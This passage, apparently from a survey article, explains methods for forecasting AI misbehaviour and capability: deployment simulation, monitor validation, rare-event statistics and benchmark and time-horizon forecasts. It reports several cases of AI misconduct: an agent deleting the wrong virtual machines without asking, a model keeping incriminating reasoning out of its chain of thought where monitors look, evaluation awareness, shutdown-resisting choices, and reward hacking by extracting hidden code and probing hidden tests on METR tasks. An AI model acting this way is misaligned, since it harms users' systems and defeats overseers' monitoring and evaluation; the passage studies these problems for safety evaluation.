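|---|---|---|
| First version, 6 March | Worse (*p* = 0.64) | Better (*p* = 0.13) |
| Revised version, 20 April | Better (*p* = 0.20) | Better (*p* = 0.006) |
| After both corrections | Worse (*p* = 0.66) | Better (*p* = 0.047) |

The miscopied number alone explains why the comparison with the "no change" baseline differs between the last two rows. With the wrong number, the baseline seemed to have missed a fourfold rise in fabricated facts, when the real rise was only 20%. One copying error in one category reversed which method had the lower average loss, so the average is weak evidence of the method's general accuracy.

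Correcting mistakes after seeing results is risky, because researchers may look harder for errors when they dislike the outcome. That seems unlikely here, since both corrections made OpenAI's method look worse.

The most secure conclusion is that the data never supported, at the usual 5% level, the researchers' registered prediction that the simulation would beat "no change". The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts is less secure. The final *p*-value is below 5%, but Williams and colleagues warn against calling it confirmatory, because they corrected the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts filed in March, the advantage was not statistically significant, even though the uncorrected error favoured their method.

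The team had also registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, and their audit found none. That result depends on their assumption that the audit would catch anything appearing at least ten times in the sample. The correlation of 0.91 and the 12 correct directions out of 13 were descriptive and mostly retrospective, so they are better treated as reasons to test the method again than as confirmation that it works. OpenAI's shorter account describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered but doesn't mention that the team revised them after the release.

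### Whether the model can recognise the simulation

Evaluation awareness could distort a simulation as well as a conventional test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the conventional tests but classed only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Many of the real conversations it took for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

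Williams and colleagues also measured *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of samples from conventional tests, depending on the type of test, and was most common in alignment tests. The simulation came within a factor of 2.6 of real use for the rates of metagaming, of explicit reasoning about being evaluated for alignment, and of conversations classed as tests.

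These results are good evidence that real conversations contain fewer clues than invented ones. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. Reassuringly, OpenAI found very little metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol replayed past traffic, and much more when it faced impossible coding tasks. Both findings cover only what the model wrote in its chain of thought, so they would miss any case where it recognised a simulation without writing about it.

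### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers. Those files may have changed by the time the developer runs the simulation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would also risk causing the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 work sessions that OpenAI employees had run with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, so that identical commands could get identical results, and a copy of the code from that time. The simulating model could also search a database of past tool responses and had read-only access to some network services.

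To test the realism, they showed another model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model mistook simulated endings made with no aids for real ones 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. As a second check, they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The second check matters more, because a simulated response can look convincing and still leave out whatever would have led the agent to misbehave.

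How realistic the simulation seems also depends on the judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the judge and picked the real session 52.5% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged simulations of its own work, it picked the real session 58% of the time, according to OpenAI. Either GPT-5.6 Sol was a better judge or the simulated tools were a worse fit for how it works.

For coding agents, the grader is a monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated at level 3, and it flagged them at that level or above 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases it did so 69% of the time. To test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed each kind of misbehaviour from its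 instructions in turn. It still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. A forecast of serious misbehaviour could therefore be much too low if a new model misbehaved in a way that the monitor's instructions didn't describe.

OpenAI has reported the outcome of at least one such forecast. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. When employees used the new model, OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude". In one case, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking.

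This is some evidence that the method works for agents, but it is weaker than the evidence from the GPT-5.4 study. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's traffic. OpenAI also published the forecast and the outcome together, and did not mention registering the forecast in advance. The comparison concerned OpenAI's own employees. They often use the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects contributed to the misbehaviour.

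### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has the conversations behind its forecasts, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to release their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these chats.

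Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for predictions based on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons. That is better than chance, but a regulator relying on them would choose the wrong model more than a third of the time.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5x to 3.1x. The difference was not statistically significant, though the test may have been too small to detect a real one. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

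An outside researcher could use WildChat to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but would need the developer's figures to check the forecast. In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI built the model, wrote the graders' instructions, made the forecasts and counted the outcomes. To its credit, it published a failed hypothesis and its own mistakes, but nobody outside the company can recount the flagged replies. An independent auditor could check the forecasts without publishing anyone's conversations, by holding the sealed forecasts and labelling a random sample of real replies by hand.

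Hand labels would also reveal the grader's mistakes, which OpenAI's comparison could not detect because it used the same grader before and after the release. The company had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but the forecasts and outcomes in the GPT-5.4 study are the grader's raw rates, uncorrected for cases it missed or flagged wrongly.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI continued to publish forecasts from deployment simulation. In April 2026, it predicted that its grader would flag about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies as harassment. It described the method as experimental and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for another.

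That forecast never got a fair test, because OpenAI had changed its simulation too much by July. In a version of the GPT-5.6 card with additions from August, OpenAI still reports no comparison but promises to prioritise such checks in future. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol's harassment rate was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the 56 forecast for GPT-5.5. Yet when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference between their harassment rates, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the measurement. OpenAI could have kept the forecast testable by running the old graders on a sample of GPT-5.5's real conversations before retiring those graders.

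The GPT-5.6 forecasts are mostly of differences between two simulations. For ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health. It also predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. These were the changes that were significant at the 10% level, with no correction for the number of categories. If OpenAI tested about 20 categories, as in the GPT-5.4 study, up to two such results would be expected by chance alone. The harmful-content forecasts have better support than the earlier ones, because the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates in those categories with a median error of 1.2x. For misalignment, the median error was 1.5x, and several errors were too large to be noise.

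In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests too, so at least part of the improvement may be real. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

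Conventional tests may not resolve this. According to the news site Transformer, mentions of being evaluated were much more common in Astra's chain of thought than in Sol's, which led the independent evaluator Apollo Research to doubt the value of its tests. Running the same monitor on real traffic after the release would not help either, because it would miss the same cases. OpenAI could instead count actions that leave a record outside the chain of thought, such as deleting files or copying passwords without permission, and compare the counts for the two models.

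## Predicting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A behaviour that never occurs in a test may still occur often in use. Suppose it occurs in a share *p* of all replies, and a developer checks *N* replies chosen independently. The chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

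If 700,000 replies contain no cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.43 per 100,000. At that rate, a service that produced a billion replies a day would produce about 4,300 cases daily. The limit assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*N*, where *N* is the number of replies tested.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

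A sample with no failures does little to separate rival forecasts. Suppose one forecaster predicts a failure once in 10 million conversations and another predicts one once in a million conversations. The chance of finding none in a million conversations is 90% if the first is right and 37% if the second is. Finding none therefore favours the first forecast by only about 2.5 to 1, although the forecasts differ tenfold.

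### What OpenAI's audit could have missed

Williams and colleagues had registered a threshold of about 3 per 100,000 replies for new kinds of misalignment. This is much higher than 3/*N* because they assumed that their audit would need ten cases, rather than one, to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour.

They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new type above the threshold, and assumed that there would be at most ten new types. Dividing the 5% equally allows each type a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If a type has a true rate θ, its expected number of cases is λ = *N*θ, and the condition is approximately

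Σ *e*^(−λ) λᵏ/*k*! ≤ 0.005, summed from *k* = 0 to 9.

The smallest λ that satisfies this is about 20, so a type is almost certain to appear at least ten times only if it would appear about 20 times on average. With about 700,000 replies, that is a rate of 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

The assumed number of types has little effect on this result. Allowing for 100 new types would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten or more cases matters much more. If the audit could recognise only half the cases, and still needed ten recognisable ones, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognise one kind of deception at all, no sample would be large enough to reveal it. The evidence that the audit is this reliable is weak, since its one known success, calculator hacking, was fairly common.

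### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

We can learn little about a query's risk from one harmless reply, because a language model can answer the same query differently each time. One query might produce a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion, but a single attempt at each would probably produce a harmless reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in probability to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

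Their method starts with a sample of *m* queries, typically 100 to 1,000, from the kind of traffic the developer expects. For each query, the researchers estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance *p* that the model's reply shows the behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p*. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

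where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Among *n* queries, the riskiest should have a score that about one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and converting back gives the forecast for the riskiest query, *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this scale. They justify the choice partly by analogy with the way models' errors fall during training, so it is a reasonable guess that has to be tested.

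For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second probability were 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast would fall to about 0.27%.

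Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They also tested how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting being shut down, in multiple-choice questions. Here they varied the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. These are the typical multiplicative errors, converted from the average errors in logarithms:

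| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: probability for the riskiest query | 47x | 235x |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a risk threshold | 6x | 4,500x |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one harmful reply | 19x | 330x |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the riskiest system prompt | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11x | 12,500x |

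The method clearly beats the baseline, but its typical error of 47x is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least 2,500. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it is safer for deciding whether to release a model.

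The errors for misaligned choices were very small, probably because many of the probabilities were high, and a forecast near 100% can't be wrong by a large factor. When no system prompt in the smaller sample had a probability above 50%, the method's error rose to about 1.5x.

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if no single query is very risky. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one across *n* queries is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this is 63%.

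Most of the tests on dangerous information used a proxy, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled each query 100 to 500 times and checked the replies for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability among up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability was below 50% in the small sample of queries but above 50% in the larger one. This figure measures recall, so it doesn't count false alarms.

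### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Repeated sampling soon becomes impractical as behaviours get rarer. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 replies. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of replies needed by sampling from a situation in which the behaviour is more common and correcting the estimate for the change.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this by altering a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They sampled *k* replies *x*ᵢ from the altered model and estimated the original model's risk as

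(1/*k*) Σ [*P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to a reply, and *h* is 1 if a grader considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies half the time, and the original model is 1/5,000 as likely to give each of those replies. Then 500 samples from the altered model will contain about 250 harmful replies, each counted as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000.

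In Angell and colleagues' tests on small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. The check was weakest for the rarest behaviours, because the reference figures came from only 10,000 ordinary samples per query. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in such a sample. For one of their main comparisons, they excluded queries with no harmful replies in the reference sample, which are the queries where a method for rare events is most needed. The method can also greatly underestimate the probability if the original model's harmful replies are of a kind that the altered model seldom produces.

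Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that testing a model with one reply per query can be very misleading. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of this rise could come from grader errors, since a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if none were harmful. But Olmo 3 7B reached only 17.9% with the same grader, so the grader is unlikely to make false alarms that often on every model.

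Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, checked estimates of probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They could do this because their models were tiny and the behaviour was very simple, producing one particular word or word fragment. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and compared its estimates with the results of 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat random sampling. Even 4.3 billion inputs would contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, so the reference figure for such an event could easily be wrong by half.

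The best method also depends on how harmful it is to underestimate a risk. Wu and Hilton's score, which is equivalent to QLIKE, gives a tenfold underestimate a penalty of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate a penalty of 1.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that one of Wu and Hilton's methods, which tends to overestimate, could rank first under scores that penalise underestimates more heavily. When the penalties were roughly equal, a less biased method did better on two of three models and about as well on the third. Wu and Hilton's score is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite without this adjustment.

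### From tested queries to new ones

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk from queries they had not tested. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful reply is at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

For instance, if one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. To check the formula, the researchers generated 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, for a total of 7,725 queries. They estimated *F* from an evaluation set containing a random 30% of the queries, then compared the predictions with the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. The predictions were close at several thresholds.

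This was a fairly easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, which contained seven or eight versions of each request on average. Almost every new query was therefore a rewording of one already tested. Putting all versions of a request in the same set would show whether the method works for unfamiliar requests.

The formula also fails when no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, because *F* is then 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new queries. With about 2,300 evaluation queries, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed the threshold by the 3/*N* rule. If 0.13% did, the chance of at least one doing so among 5,400 new queries would be over 99%. Predicting beyond the highest tested risk requires an assumption about the tail, such as the one Jones and colleagues make.

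### Where validation runs out

Researchers can check these forecasts only for behaviours that are frequent enough to count in a larger sample. They make a forecast from a small part of the data and compare it with the rest. Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts used 100 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among 500,000 queries, but they built that set by reusing 100,000 queries, so it could not contain a new, riskier one.

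Jones and colleagues argue that going from 1,000 queries to a billion, a millionfold increase, requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That would be true if the line stayed straight, but they had no larger sample to check whether it did. In a separate test of which AI model would write the most effective attacks, their forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

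Success at a larger scale is also weak evidence that the method will work under new conditions. The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. Suppose a coding agent deletes backups only when it has administrator access, and no test gives it that access. The probability of the behaviour is then zero for every test query, however many the developer runs, so the developer has no tail to fit. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the imbalance. They warn that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities or tools create failures that old conversations don't bring out.

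A determined user breaks the assumption differently, by choosing each query based on the last reply. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, someone who repeats it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. The user can also change the wording. When Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies per request from Llama 3.1 8B, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful reply. With the riskiest of 25 rewordings of each request, 61% did. The rewordings were not designed as attacks, so a skilled attacker might do better.

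Developers can search for rare failures directly, by optimising the wording of queries or training the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that this can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others. A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. To forecast the risk from determined users, a developer could predict what share of testers will make the model fail within a fixed number of attempts, and then count how many do. The result would apply only to attackers with similar skill, tools and patience.

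## Predicting capability when the test itself changes

Forecasts of capability are often hard to check because the test changes between the forecast and the result. The test's makers may find faults in the questions, somebody may run the model with different software, or the model may become too good for the test to measure. Lack of data is seldom the main problem, because anyone with access to a model can run it on a few hundred questions.

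### Predicting scores from smaller models

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train a series of small models and extend the trend. The quantity that is easiest to extend is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It tends to fall smoothly as computing power *C* increases, roughly following

loss = *a* + *b*/*C*ᵏ,

where the developer estimates *a*, *b* and *k* from the small models.

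Scores on some tasks stayed near zero as models grew and then rose suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose four models of increasing size get each digit of an eight-digit sum right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If only a completely correct answer counts and the mistakes are independent, they score 1.7%, 5.8%, 17% and 43%. A developer who drew a straight line through the first two scores would predict 14% for the largest model. A straight line through the first two per-digit accuracies would instead predict 90% per digit, and raising that to the eighth power gives the correct score of 43%.

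In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues described another difficulty with multiple-choice tests, which is that the developer also has to predict how the model will spread its probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% is marked correct if its most probable wrong answer has 35%, but not if that answer has 45%.

### Predicting from a model's other scores

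Once a new model exists, a few of its scores can be used to predict the rest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores were available for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs, and their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

It first converts each score *s* to its log odds, ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. It then looks for two numbers for each model, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and two weights for each benchmark, *v*₁ and *v*₂, such that

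log odds ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

The program holds the weights fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the values settle. If a model's numbers are 2 and 0.5 and a benchmark's weights are 0.6 and −0.4, the log odds are 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, which gives a predicted score of 73%. Two numbers per model may be enough, since two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared.

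When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores from the program, its median error was 4.6 points. They also ran a test closer to real forecasting, with 27 newly released models. The program used only data from before each model's release and five of that model's scores, and its median error was 4.83 points.

Whether this is accurate enough depends on how the prediction will be used. An error of five points hardly matters to someone deciding whether a model is worth testing further, but it is too large for ranking leading models a point or two apart. Part of the error comes from the published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points and that a different harness can shift a score by more than 5. The hidden scores were also ones that somebody had chosen to publish, so the program may do worse on benchmarks that developers leave out of their announcements.

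### What forecasters expected of 2025

Predicting the performance of models that nobody has built yet is harder. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted AI's best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column of the table below shows the actual rise in score divided by the predicted rise.

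| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 78%, or 56% with o3 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 102%, or 104% with o3 |

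The median forecasts beat a prediction of "no change" on all five benchmarks and were very close on two. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time people were answering, which raised two of the starting scores. Some respondents still reasoned from the old figure of 55% for SWE-bench Verified, so they predicted a larger rise than those who knew about o3.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's analysis of people's written reasons suggests that some had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. The question was about the best *reported* score, so these respondents had to predict both how capable the models would be and how much the companies would disclose.

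Two of the outcomes came from incomplete tests, which matters much more for RE-Bench than for Cybench. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. With the missing task, the score would have been between 80% and 82.5%. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of seven tasks, on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong human solution. The model averaged 1.13 on those five, close to the forecast of 1.1, but its average on all seven might have been further from the forecast. It would have been 0.95 if the model had scored 0.5 on both missing tasks, and 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on both.

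Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3%, 6.3 points above the forecast, and described the forecast as "fairly close". After publication, the outcome was corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error. Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but nobody could score those forecasts because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

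### When the questions are faulty

The forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's faults make this uncertain. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down to 80%, because earlier estimates of the share of faulty questions were 5% to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

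That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed on those problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the median forecast of 88% would have been impossible. The limit must be somewhat higher than 84%, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores. The 80.9% could therefore overstate or understate how well the best model programmed.

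The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath has a similar weakness. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the original problems. The forecasters correctly predicted the score on the original version, but to find out whether they were also right about mathematical ability, someone would have to run the best model of December 2025 on the corrected version.

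### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high by the first score and about 20 points too low by the second.

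The foundation compares models by their scores on the standard harness because it is the same for every company's model. The other score is closer to what a customer might get with software designed for the model. But someone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would mistake part of the software's effect for progress in the model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

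Kwa, West and colleagues proposed METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to interpret. They meant the measure to outlast individual benchmarks. Task length has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score.

METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, researchers estimate the length. A model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026) describes the chance that it succeeds at a task of length *t* by a curve equivalent to

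*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β].

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the model should complete 80% of tasks that take people about 70 minutes and 37% of those that take them 30 hours.

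The horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 12 hours, or that it has an even chance of completing each 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

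Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake. It chose *h* and β to maximise

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. Subtracting β² favours small values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. To see why this matters, suppose the results show that a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. The formula then implies that *h* = 4^(1/β) hours. If β is 1, the horizon is 4 hours, but if β is 0.7, it is about 7 hours. For strong models, which succeed at most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% further to the right.

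Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models and their results had not changed. A 15-hour forecast that matched the measured horizon in February could have been 25% too high in March.

### Why high values are unstable

METR's suite had about 230 tasks at the time, and none took people longer than 30 hours. For the strongest models, the curve crosses 50% success near the upper end of this range, where there are few tasks, so its position there depends partly on results for much easier tasks.

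A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR's analyst replaced those failures with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The unexpected failures at easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length. Without them, a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A forecaster who had predicted 12 hours would have seemed to overestimate the model, even though its results had only improved.

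The problem also affects weaker models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down.

Other reasonable choices also change the result for Opus 4.6. Fitting a differently shaped curve lowers its 50% horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few research problems in which the model has to make a program run better, which Opus 4.6 seems to be good at in general. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

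The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest probably include some where people were unusually slow, and correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. These corrections partly offset each other, so it is unclear whether the published values are too high or too low.

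The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. The error would not be uniform if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

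Even a correct ratio may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast within that 2-to-30-minute range may be wrong by a factor of three because of a tiny error about ability.

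### A forecast with three possible errors

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

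The table compares the results with Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. She was predicting the longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, not this model's result, so the comparison is only an illustration.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Error of a 24-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.1 times too high |
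| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3 times too low |
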